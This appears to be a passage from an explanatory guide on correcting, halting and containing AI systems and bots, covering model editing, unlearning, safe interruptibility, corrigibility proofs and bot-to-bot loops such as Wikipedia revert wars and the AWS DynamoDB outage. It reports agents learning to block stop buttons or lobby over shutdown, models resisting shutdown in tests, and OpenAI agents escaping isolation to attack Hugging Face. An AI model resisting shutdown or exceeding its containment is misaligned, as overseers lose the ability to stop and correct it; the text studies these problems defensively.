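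An instruction can also cue learned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it to be malicious, which was meant to stop the habit spreading. When they later told the model not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, it gave many bad answers, but the original GPT-4.1 did not. The old instruction that returned to Grok in July 2025 had very similar wording, though there is no evidence that Grok's training had a similar flaw. The experiment is another reason to retest existing instructions after changing a model.

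The forum bot's owner might add 500 lost-pet notices to the training posts and mark them all as acceptable. The owner should then test the new model not only on lost-pet notices but also on posts with phone numbers in other sections, such as second-hand bicycles, because the model may have learned only that phone numbers are fine near the word "cat".

Checking a model's internal activity may help to find hidden faults. The OpenAI researchers identified a pattern they called a "toxic persona", which also appears when a model processes the speech of unpleasant characters. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the ordinary test still showed no misaligned answers.

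Engineers can also steer the model by changing such patterns directly while it runs. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the owner can switch it off at once. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test on a model with 70 billion parameters (mostly weights) that training on bad financial advice had made misaligned. Steering it towards honesty cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. That is still too many to leave the model in service, but steering might reduce harm while engineers prepare a better fix.

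### Editing facts and removing them

If the trouble is a single false fact, retraining the whole model seems excessive. Weight editing tries to change only the fact. In a well-known method called ROME, engineers first find a layer of the model that seems to hold the fact. The layer's weights form a table *W*. For a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, the layer receives a list of numbers *k* and returns *Wk*, which later layers turn into "Paris". To make it return a different result *v*, the simplest version of the method adds this to the table:

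Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edit works for the Eiffel Tower. For another subject with the list *j*, the result shifts by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*j*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

This is zero only if *j* and *k* are at right angles. If *k* is (1, 0) and *j* is (0.6, 0.8), the other subject receives 60% of a change that nobody meant for it. One such error may not matter, but the errors add up over many edits.

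AlphaEdit, a later method, allows only changes at right angles to a sample of facts that the model should keep. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and then made far more edits. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a test that replaces true facts with false ones.

| Edits made | Edit worked | Edit worked when reworded | Neighbouring facts left alone |
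| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 93% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 61% | 53% |

An edit counts as working if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a 49% success rate is no better than tossing a coin. The model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. The method largely failed on two newer models with a different internal layout. After only 2,000 edits, the edited models often produced incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a bug in the published code was the cause.

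Other methods fail much sooner. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two of them cut a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on three language tests to almost zero after 100 edits, while the paper's own method kept the scores within 1–2% of the original model's after 500.

An owner in an emergency might need only one edit, which avoids the build-up of damage. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) finds that single edits often fail too when tested more realistically. On one set of questions, ROME's success rate fell from 96% in the usual tests to 74% in more realistic ones, and that of a related method, MEMIT, fell from 95% to 69%.

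A model may also repeat a corrected fact without being able to use it. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of updating five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 283 recent findings about cancer treatments. Further training worked best, raising scores by 49 percentage points on the original questions, 36 on reworded versions and 19 when the two treatments were swapped. It did almost nothing for open-ended comparisons or treatment recommendations. The models also lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates as new ones were added.

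The same models improved by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question when the prompt included the correct evidence. This is a good reason to correct a fact in the instructions first, even if somebody plans to change the weights later. The difficulty is choosing what to include. When a search program had to find the evidence, one common method found the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time, and the gain on the original question was just 11 points. But searching didn't damage anything else the models knew.

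Sometimes the owner wants the model to lose knowledge, such as private details about a person. This is called unlearning, and ordinary tests can make it look much more successful than it is. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model with 3 billion parameters forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. After they used one method, RMU, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, which described the disaster without naming it, raised this to 80%. Adding reversed questions, which gave a fact and asked which event it belonged to, raised it to 100%.

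Another method, GradDiff, removed most of the facts but cut the model's score on unrelated general knowledge from 86% to 64%. The researchers' own method left 4% of the facts without such damage. Most of the older methods, but not RMU, improved a good deal when they trained on a wider range of questions. The test is deliberately strict, since a fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to any one of many rewordings of the question. That seems the right standard for private information.

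Unlearned facts can also return. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after several common unlearning methods, models quickly recovered the missing knowledge when researchers trained them on it again. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites work in which even training on other material brought removed knowledge back. An owner who has removed something from a model should therefore repeat the unlearning test after every later round of training.

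### Making learned abilities removable

Editing and unlearning cause damage because abilities share weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to control where a model learns an ability, so that staff can later delete that ability much as they would switch off an action group. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this during training. For each example, the training program normally calculates how far to move every weight. Gradient routing sets some of these movements to zero, so that chosen examples can change only chosen parts of the model.

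The main test used a small, 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's ability to write about forests, which featured in a fifth of the stories.

1. They added extra units to some layers of the model.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they limited or reversed learning in the original units of those layers, so that the extra units took on the forest material.
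3. They deleted the extra units, then trained the model very briefly on other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

When Cloud and colleagues had labelled only some of the forest stories, the deletion method worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. This seems to be because related material collects in the same place. In a model of 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one position, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" gathered there as well. This helps when nobody can label every harmful example, but deleting what the model has learned about California might also delete some of what it has learned about Oregon. They also applied the deletion method to a model of 700 million parameters.

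Selective gradient masking, an improved version from 2025, confines the target material more strictly to a dedicated set of weights. Its developers trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. Relearning that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after removal with RMU. When some articles were wrongly labelled, the method also preserved other knowledge better than leaving the labelled articles out of training did, for the same amount of forgetting.

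FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, separates whole sources of data. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, alongside a shared part trained on public text. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert without retraining the rest, though the model loses whatever that expert contributed. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, which is much closer to the size of models in everyday use. But leaving out an expert doesn't remove abilities the model also learned from the public text.

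None of these methods work on a model already trained in the ordinary way, so the developer has to guess before training which abilities people may want to remove, just as a programmer has to guess which actions will need a switch.

### How interruptions distort learning

If a bot goes on learning while it works, stopping it can affect what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn that going outside earns little reward, and stay indoors even on dry days.

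Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Suppose the robot earns 7 points for staying in to sort. Going out earns nothing in itself, but once outside, the robot can earn 10 points for carrying boxes or 2 for coming straight back. It rains on half the days, and on those days a person makes the robot come back.

Both methods keep an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow each action. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, give the rule for the first one, Q-learning. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, it is:

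new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + best next *Q* − old *Q*),

where α determines how fast the robot learns. The other method, Sarsa, uses the *Q* of the action that the robot took next, whether or not it was the best one.

Suppose the robot's estimate for going out is 10, α is ½ and it rains. The next action is the forced return, worth 2.

- With Q-learning, the new estimate is 10 + ½ × (0 + 10 − 10) = 10. Carrying boxes is still the best thing to do outside, so the interruption changes nothing.
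- With Sarsa, the new estimate is 10 + ½ × (0 + 2 − 10) = 6. That is already less than the 7 points for staying in.

Over many days, Sarsa's estimate averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, which is less than the 7 for sorting, so the robot stays indoors. If people brought it in on a fraction *p* of days, the average would be 10 − 8*p*, and the robot would prefer sorting once *p* was above 3/8. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this by making it learn from the action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one the person forced on it.

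Q-learning's protection works only if the software records the robot's forced return as a separate action. If the software instead records a rainy day as "carried boxes, earned 2 points", because the robot was trying to carry boxes when somebody picked it up, the estimate for carrying falls to an average of 6 and the Q-learning robot stays indoors as well. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted days to learn what carrying is worth. Riedl and Harrison object that engineers have to find a suitable schedule of interruptions by trial and error, which limits the method's use.

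A robot that learns from rewards may learn to interfere with its own stop button. It sometimes tries random actions, and if one of these blocks the way to the button, nobody can stop the robot. It then works for longer and receives more reward, so it may block the way again. Hiding the button from the robot doesn't help, since it can learn that locking a door increases its reward without knowing why. Giving it extra reward to make up for lost time is hard to get right, because too much would give it a reason to seek interruptions.

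Their solution is to switch the robot's sensors to a simulation when somebody presses the button. The robot keeps working and earning rewards in the simulation while a person steers the real machine to safety. This requires a simulation that the robot can't tell apart from the real world, and they tested the idea only in simple grid worlds.

One of their tests suggests an easier solution for many owners, which is to finish training before anyone uses the button. A simulated robot trained this way did not try to disable it. Interruptions reduced the robot's total reward from 9,967 points to 5,655, but it had stopped learning, so the loss did not change its behaviour. Most language models are similar, because their weights do not change while they work. The distortion can still occur later if a developer trains the next version on records of past jobs and counts every halted job as a failure.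 Labelling the halted jobs lets the developer leave them out, or judge only the part before the halt.

### Agents that accept correction

A system that can plan ahead may avoid interruption without ever having experienced one. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what goals a programmer could give an agent so that it would not mind people changing or stopping it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

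- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Apart from this, it does its normal job.

Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show why the second and third requirements conflict. The agent in charge earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, and can build ten cars in each period. Once people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent obeys the button, but it can also build one fewer petrol car and spend the effort on lobbying people to press the button later. It gives up 2 points by lobbying, while each extra period of petrol production earns it 20 points instead of 10. In the simulation, the agent lobbies whenever this has any effect. If it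 is persuasive enough, people never press the button.

The obvious remedy is to make sure the agent loses nothing from the change. If electric cars earn 2 points after people press the button, the agent gains nothing from delay and stops lobbying. At 2.5 points, however, it lobbies for people to press the button sooner. The reward has to be exactly right, and in a real factory nobody would know the right number in advance. Armstrong proposed having the agent calculate the compensation itself when someone presses the button.

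Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth requirement, about new agents, and concluded that the problem was wide open. Holtman later built on Armstrong's idea and proved that an added safety layer could meet all five requirements. The proof covers only worlds without forces strong enough to break the layer. Holtman has since described an agent that meets every requirement but is still harder to correct than people would like.

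In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2025) proves that this difficulty is general. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, so that they have no reason to give up anything for more time. Another proposal is to keep the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats someone reaching for the switch as useful information. The agent loses this reason to allow the shutdown if it becomes confident that it knows better.

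These proofs are about agents whose goals a programmer can write as a formula. Nobody can extract such a formula from a trained language model, so nobody can yet check whether the model meets the five requirements. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on this problem but have no robust solution.

Holtman points out that for limited systems, it is often enough to build an off switch that the machine cannot damage or stop people from using. The forum bot is such a system as long as its password only lets it moderate posts. An advanced agent with an internet connection is much harder to contain, because it may find or build new ways to act that the switch's designer did not know about.

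## When bots interact with other bots

Stopping or repairing a bot helps only if somebody knows which one to stop or repair. Two bots can cause harm together while each does what its owner intended, and neither owner will find a fault by inspecting their own bot. Little Italy's factory bots ruined a currency this way. Mowbray saw two bots make Cpdee MOO, a Brazilian community, unusable just by talking.

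### One question becomes 1,024

Whenever somebody asked an existing bot a question containing a certain word, it answered aloud with a phrase that contained a second word. A user then built another bot that responded to the second word by asking the first bot two questions containing the first word. The bots could share a room quietly until a user asked a question with either word in it. After that, the number of messages grew with every round until people could no longer use the room.

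The user did this on purpose, but Mowbray points out that two designers could produce the same effect by accident. The owner of the answering bot would find nothing to repair, because the bot gave one answer to each question, as intended.

In each round, the first bot answers every waiting question and the second asks two new ones for each answer. Starting from one question, after *n* rounds there are

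questions = 2ⁿ.

After ten rounds, the number reaches 1,024. By then the bots have sent 3,069 messages, including answers. If each round takes three seconds, this takes half a minute.

The table compares some ways of stopping bots that are interacting with each other. The message cap allows each bot ten messages a round. Under the noise rule, which Mowbray suggests, the bots stay silent if the previous round had more than 30 messages.

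| Measure | Questions in round 10 | Bot messages in ten rounds | What happens afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,024 | 3,069 | The count keeps doubling |
| Disable the answering bot after round 5 | 0 | 93 | Nothing, as nobody answers the last 32 questions |
| Disable the asking bot after round 5 | 0 | 125 | Nothing, once the other bot has answered those 32 |
| Cap each bot's rate | 10 | 159 | The bots send 20 messages a round indefinitely |
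| Stay silent above the noise level | 0 | 93 | Nothing, until a user asks another question with a trigger word |

Either bot's owner can end the loop alone. An ignore list like Cobot's would be better still, because it would let the answering bot ignore the other bot and keep answering people.

The last two rows assume that the bots discard unsent messages. If the asking bot saves its surplus questions instead, it has 66 in its queue after ten rounds under the cap. If somebody then disabled the answering bot, the asking bot could still send questions for nearly seven more rounds. Under the noise rule, bots that saved unanswered messages would start again as soon as the room went quiet.

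Whether a loop grows depends on the average number of new questions each question leads to, which here is two. If the answering bot ignored 60% of questions at random, the average would fall to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the loop would die out after an average of five questions, including the first. People would find such a bot annoying, but a designer can prevent runaway growth this way without knowing which other bots will be in the room.

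### The dispute over Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has far more bots than a MOO, and researchers have disagreed about how often its bots work against each other. Both sides counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years, from 2001 to 2010, and identified 1,549 bots. They found reverts by computing a fingerprint of each article's full text after every edit and checking whether it matched an earlier one. A bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans three times. The average was 24 for bots on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The researchers thought the likely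 cause was that people ran their bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

They also gave reasons for caution. Bots make many more edits than people do, but a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. A central database called Wikidata took over those links in 2013, and the researchers believed the conflict had since ended.

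Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most reverts between bots were conflicts. They collected 924,945 of these reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, 561,936 of them in articles, and then looked at what the bots had been doing.

In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. With the community's approval, it was removing links that Wikidata had made redundant. In another case, editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, then changed the name back seven months later. Each time, a bot updated an old title so that it led readers to the right page. The second bot's edit counts as a revert of the first bot's edit, although both bots were doing the same job.

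Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest using the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They found more than 60 patterns in these summaries and checked random samples by hand. Routine work on links and redirects accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the other bot never reverted back. They concluded that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

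The second study is more convincing because it examined what the edits were for. Both researchers were insiders who had edited Wikipedia for over ten years and worked for the foundation that runs it, but they published their data and code. A weakness is that a bot's edit summary describes what its programmer meant it to do. CyberBot II, for example, reported that it was rescuing a source when a bug was making it delete references.

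That bug caused one of the genuine conflicts between bots. In July 2016, CyberBot II kept removing parts of references, and AnomieBOT, which was meant to fix broken references, kept restoring them. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. CyberBot II's owner disabled the bot soon after editors complained, and fixed the bug.

Mathbot and FrescoBot also undid each other's edits, although neither had a bug. Mathbot added links to lists of mathematical topics in a long form. FrescoBot, which shortened links of that form wherever it found them, changed Mathbot's links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anybody noticed. Mathbot's owner changed the bot once somebody raised the matter.

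Fights between bots can therefore be rare and still last for years. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) repeats the finding that some pairs of bots reverted each other for years without people noticing, which is compatible with Geiger and Halfaker's figures. Wikipedia's editors had already resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, but a slow fight attracts little attention.

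### The AWS outage of October 2025

Bots with the same owner can also clash. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two automated processes erased DynamoDB's addresses for the Northern Virginia region.

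A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently so that one can carry on if another fails. On the night of 19 October:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began applying it. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
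3. The second Enactor started deleting plans that were much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address in the record.

The missing plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

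| Pacific time | What happened | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m. | The addresses disappeared | |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause | 50 minutes |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed | 37 minutes |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finished restoring the records | 70 minutes |
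| 2:40 a.m. | The last stored copies of the bad record expired | 15 minutes |

That is a correction time of 2 hours 52 minutes, but the disruption lasted over 14 hours. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its connections to them. At 2:25 a.m. it tried to restore them all. There were so many connections to restore that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After 1 hour 49 minutes they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and 74 minutes later the connections were back. Clearing a backlog of network settings took another 5 hours 8 minutes, and engineers did not lift the last limits on starting new servers until 1:50 p.m.

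AWS had also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide by the time it published its account, though it did not say when. It said it would fix the fault before turning them back on. AWS owned every copy, so it could disable them all without anyone else's agreement.

Each Enactor followed a sensible rule. The first checked its plan before starting, and the second deleted old plans after finishing. The first should have checked again immediately before each write, for the same reason the forum's enforcement point checks each deletion just before carrying it out. The clean-up should also have skipped any plan that was in use. Either check would have kept the addresses in place, though with only the second, DynamoDB might have run on an old list for a while.

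### Ash and Flux

AI agents can also get stuck in a loop of replies to each other. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Each message led to one reply, so the conversation continued without growing. The agents eventually designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

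Shapira and colleagues give two accounts of how long this lasted. Their paper, released on 23 February 2026, gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and says the owner intervened. Their web version gives about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents removed their own scheduled jobs. One hour is more likely to be right, because they checked the cases against the agents' logs when they made the website. The experiment ended on 17 February, nine days after the conversation began, which may explain the longer figure.

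The researchers had the idea after a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it. The exchange ended after about six minutes, when Flux resolved the confusion.

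### Loop detection

A program can look for loops by checking whether something keeps returning to an earlier state, as Tsvetkova and colleagues did with their fingerprints. On Wikipedia, it could raise an alarm when two bots have each restored their own version of a page three times. This alarm would have caught CyberBot II and AnomieBOT on the first day if they reverted each other at a steady rate.

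The main difficulty in detecting conflicts between bots is false alarms. Geiger and Halfaker's figures include about 30,600 reverts made within 180 days of the edit, on pages where the two bots had reverted each other. Only about 3,000 of these were known or possible conflicts, so an alarm based on that rule would be wrong about nine times in ten. On one page where bots report vandals, Geiger and Halfaker recorded 54,946 reverts between bots, because some bots were adding reports and others were removing them once an administrator had dealt with them. A detector needs a list of such arrangements, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

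Fingerprints are of little use in conversations between language models, which can loop without repeating a sentence. A better test for Ash and Flux would be whether they were still working towards something a person had asked for. Another program could judge this, but it would make mistakes. It is more reliable to limit every conversation between agents to a set number of messages, such as 40, unless a person approves more.

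Loop detection would not have helped AWS either, because the Enactors' fatal sequence happened only once.

### Rate caps

A cap slows a loop whatever its cause, so the programmer does not need to foresee which bots will meet. In the Cpdee example, it cut the number of messages from 3,069 to 159. But the loop keeps running, and a cap has no effect on a loop that is already slow. No workable cap would have stopped Mathbot and FrescoBot, which reverted each other 41 times in two and a half years.

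Twenty bots that each keep to a cap of ten messages a minute can still post 200 a minute between them, so the room needs its own cap. When the room reaches that cap, the software should drop bots' messages before people's.

Caps also hold back useful work. AWS's limits helped its servers recover, but they made many customers' requests for new servers fail. AWS now plans to adjust some of its limits based on the length of the waiting queue, so that they tighten only when the system is falling behind.

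### Markers on automatic messages

Email has had this problem for decades. Two people go on holiday, each sets up an automatic reply, and the replies answer each other. Mowbray mentions that this sometimes happens on mailing lists. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard RFC 3834, specifies that programs should not blindly answer every message. It also defines an "Auto-Submitted" line for the headers of automatic replies, and programs should not reply to a message that has this line.

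Moore also describes a worse fault, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several others and each of those does the same, as happened in the Cpdee loop. If the asking bot had marked its questions and the answering bot had respected the marker, one question from a user would have produced one answer and two more questions, and the exchange would have ended there.

The marker works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. The user who built the asking bot wanted a loop and would have left the marker out. Many holiday responders therefore keep a list of people they have answered recently and reply to each person only once every several days, which breaks the loop even if the other program ignores the standard.

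A complete ban on automatic replies would be too strict for AI agents that have to work together. They could use a counter instead. A person's message is numbered 0, each reply is numbered one higher than the message it answers, and no bot replies to a message numbered 5. In Cpdee MOO, the two bots would have sent 13 messages and stopped. But if either bot restarts the count with each message, the limit never takes effect, so the software that carries the messages should keep the count. Even then, the count may be lost when an agent reads something in one place and acts on it in another.

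### Automatic cut-outs

An automatic cut-out stops bots when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person. For example, the MOO's software could mute every bot in a room once they had sent 50 messages between them in a minute, without needing to identify the bot responsible. Unless the bots have limits of their own, only an automatic cut-out is fast enough to stop a loop that fills the room with messages in half a minute.

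A cut-out can itself cause damage if its measurement is wrong. On the morning of the AWS outage, new servers were coming into service before their network settings had arrived. The load balancers, which share requests among servers, use health checks to remove faulty equipment. These checks alternately failed and succeeded, so working equipment went in and out of service. The extra work slowed the health checks, and automatic cut-outs then took more capacity away from customers.

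AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled these cut-outs at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back into use. They turned the cut-outs back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Any cut-out should have a limit like this and its own off switch.

A cut-out that halts every moderation bot on a forum would give spammers a reason to trigger it. Muting the bots in a chat room is much less risky, because people can still talk.

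### Halting several owners' bots together

Halting one bot breaks a loop, but the others may keep acting on its last output. Suppose the forum splits its spam work between two bots with different owners. One labels posts as spam and the other deletes labelled posts. If the first bot wrongly labels 500 posts before its owner halts it, the second bot will keep deleting them for nearly 17 minutes at 30 a minute. The second bot's owner will see no fault, because that bot is working as designed.

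When one bot deletes items that another has labelled, the deleting bot should check, just before each deletion, that the labelling bot is still in service. Each label should also carry the time and the name of the bot that made it, so that staff can cancel every label from the past hour at once. Cancelling the labels would not help if the deleting bot had already copied them into its own list.

Halting the wrong bot can make the damage last. If an administrator had blocked AnomieBOT in July 2016, the reverts would have stopped and the pages would have looked stable, but CyberBot II's broken references would have stayed. Similarly, halting the first Enactor just after it had written the old plan would not have prevented the second from deleting that plan.

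When staff can't tell which bot is at fault, they should take these steps:

1. Pause every bot that can change the affected pages or data, including those that seem healthy.
2. Empty or review the bots' queues, and cancel recent outputs that other bots may still use.
3. Repair the shared data by hand.
4. Restart the bots one at a time, and watch what each does to the others' work.

Step 4 can take a long time. After Mathbot restarted, for example, its conflict with FrescoBot might not have reappeared for two months. Running FrescoBot on the affected pages straight away would be quicker.

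The first step is the hardest because control is divided among the bots' owners, as Perez describes for AI agents. A website can block every bot on its own pages, but only the owners can halt their bots everywhere, so somebody has to know who the owners are. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

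Owners may also disagree about whether anything is wrong. Mathbot's lists included links that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage, and other bots kept changing them. Mathbot's owner thought these links were useful and wanted the other bots to skip them. Dozens of people debated this for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing to keep separate lists for the mathematicians. Owners who share a space should agree in advance that any of them can have all the bots involved in a dispute paused for a day, so that the bots don't keep undoing each other's work while people argue.
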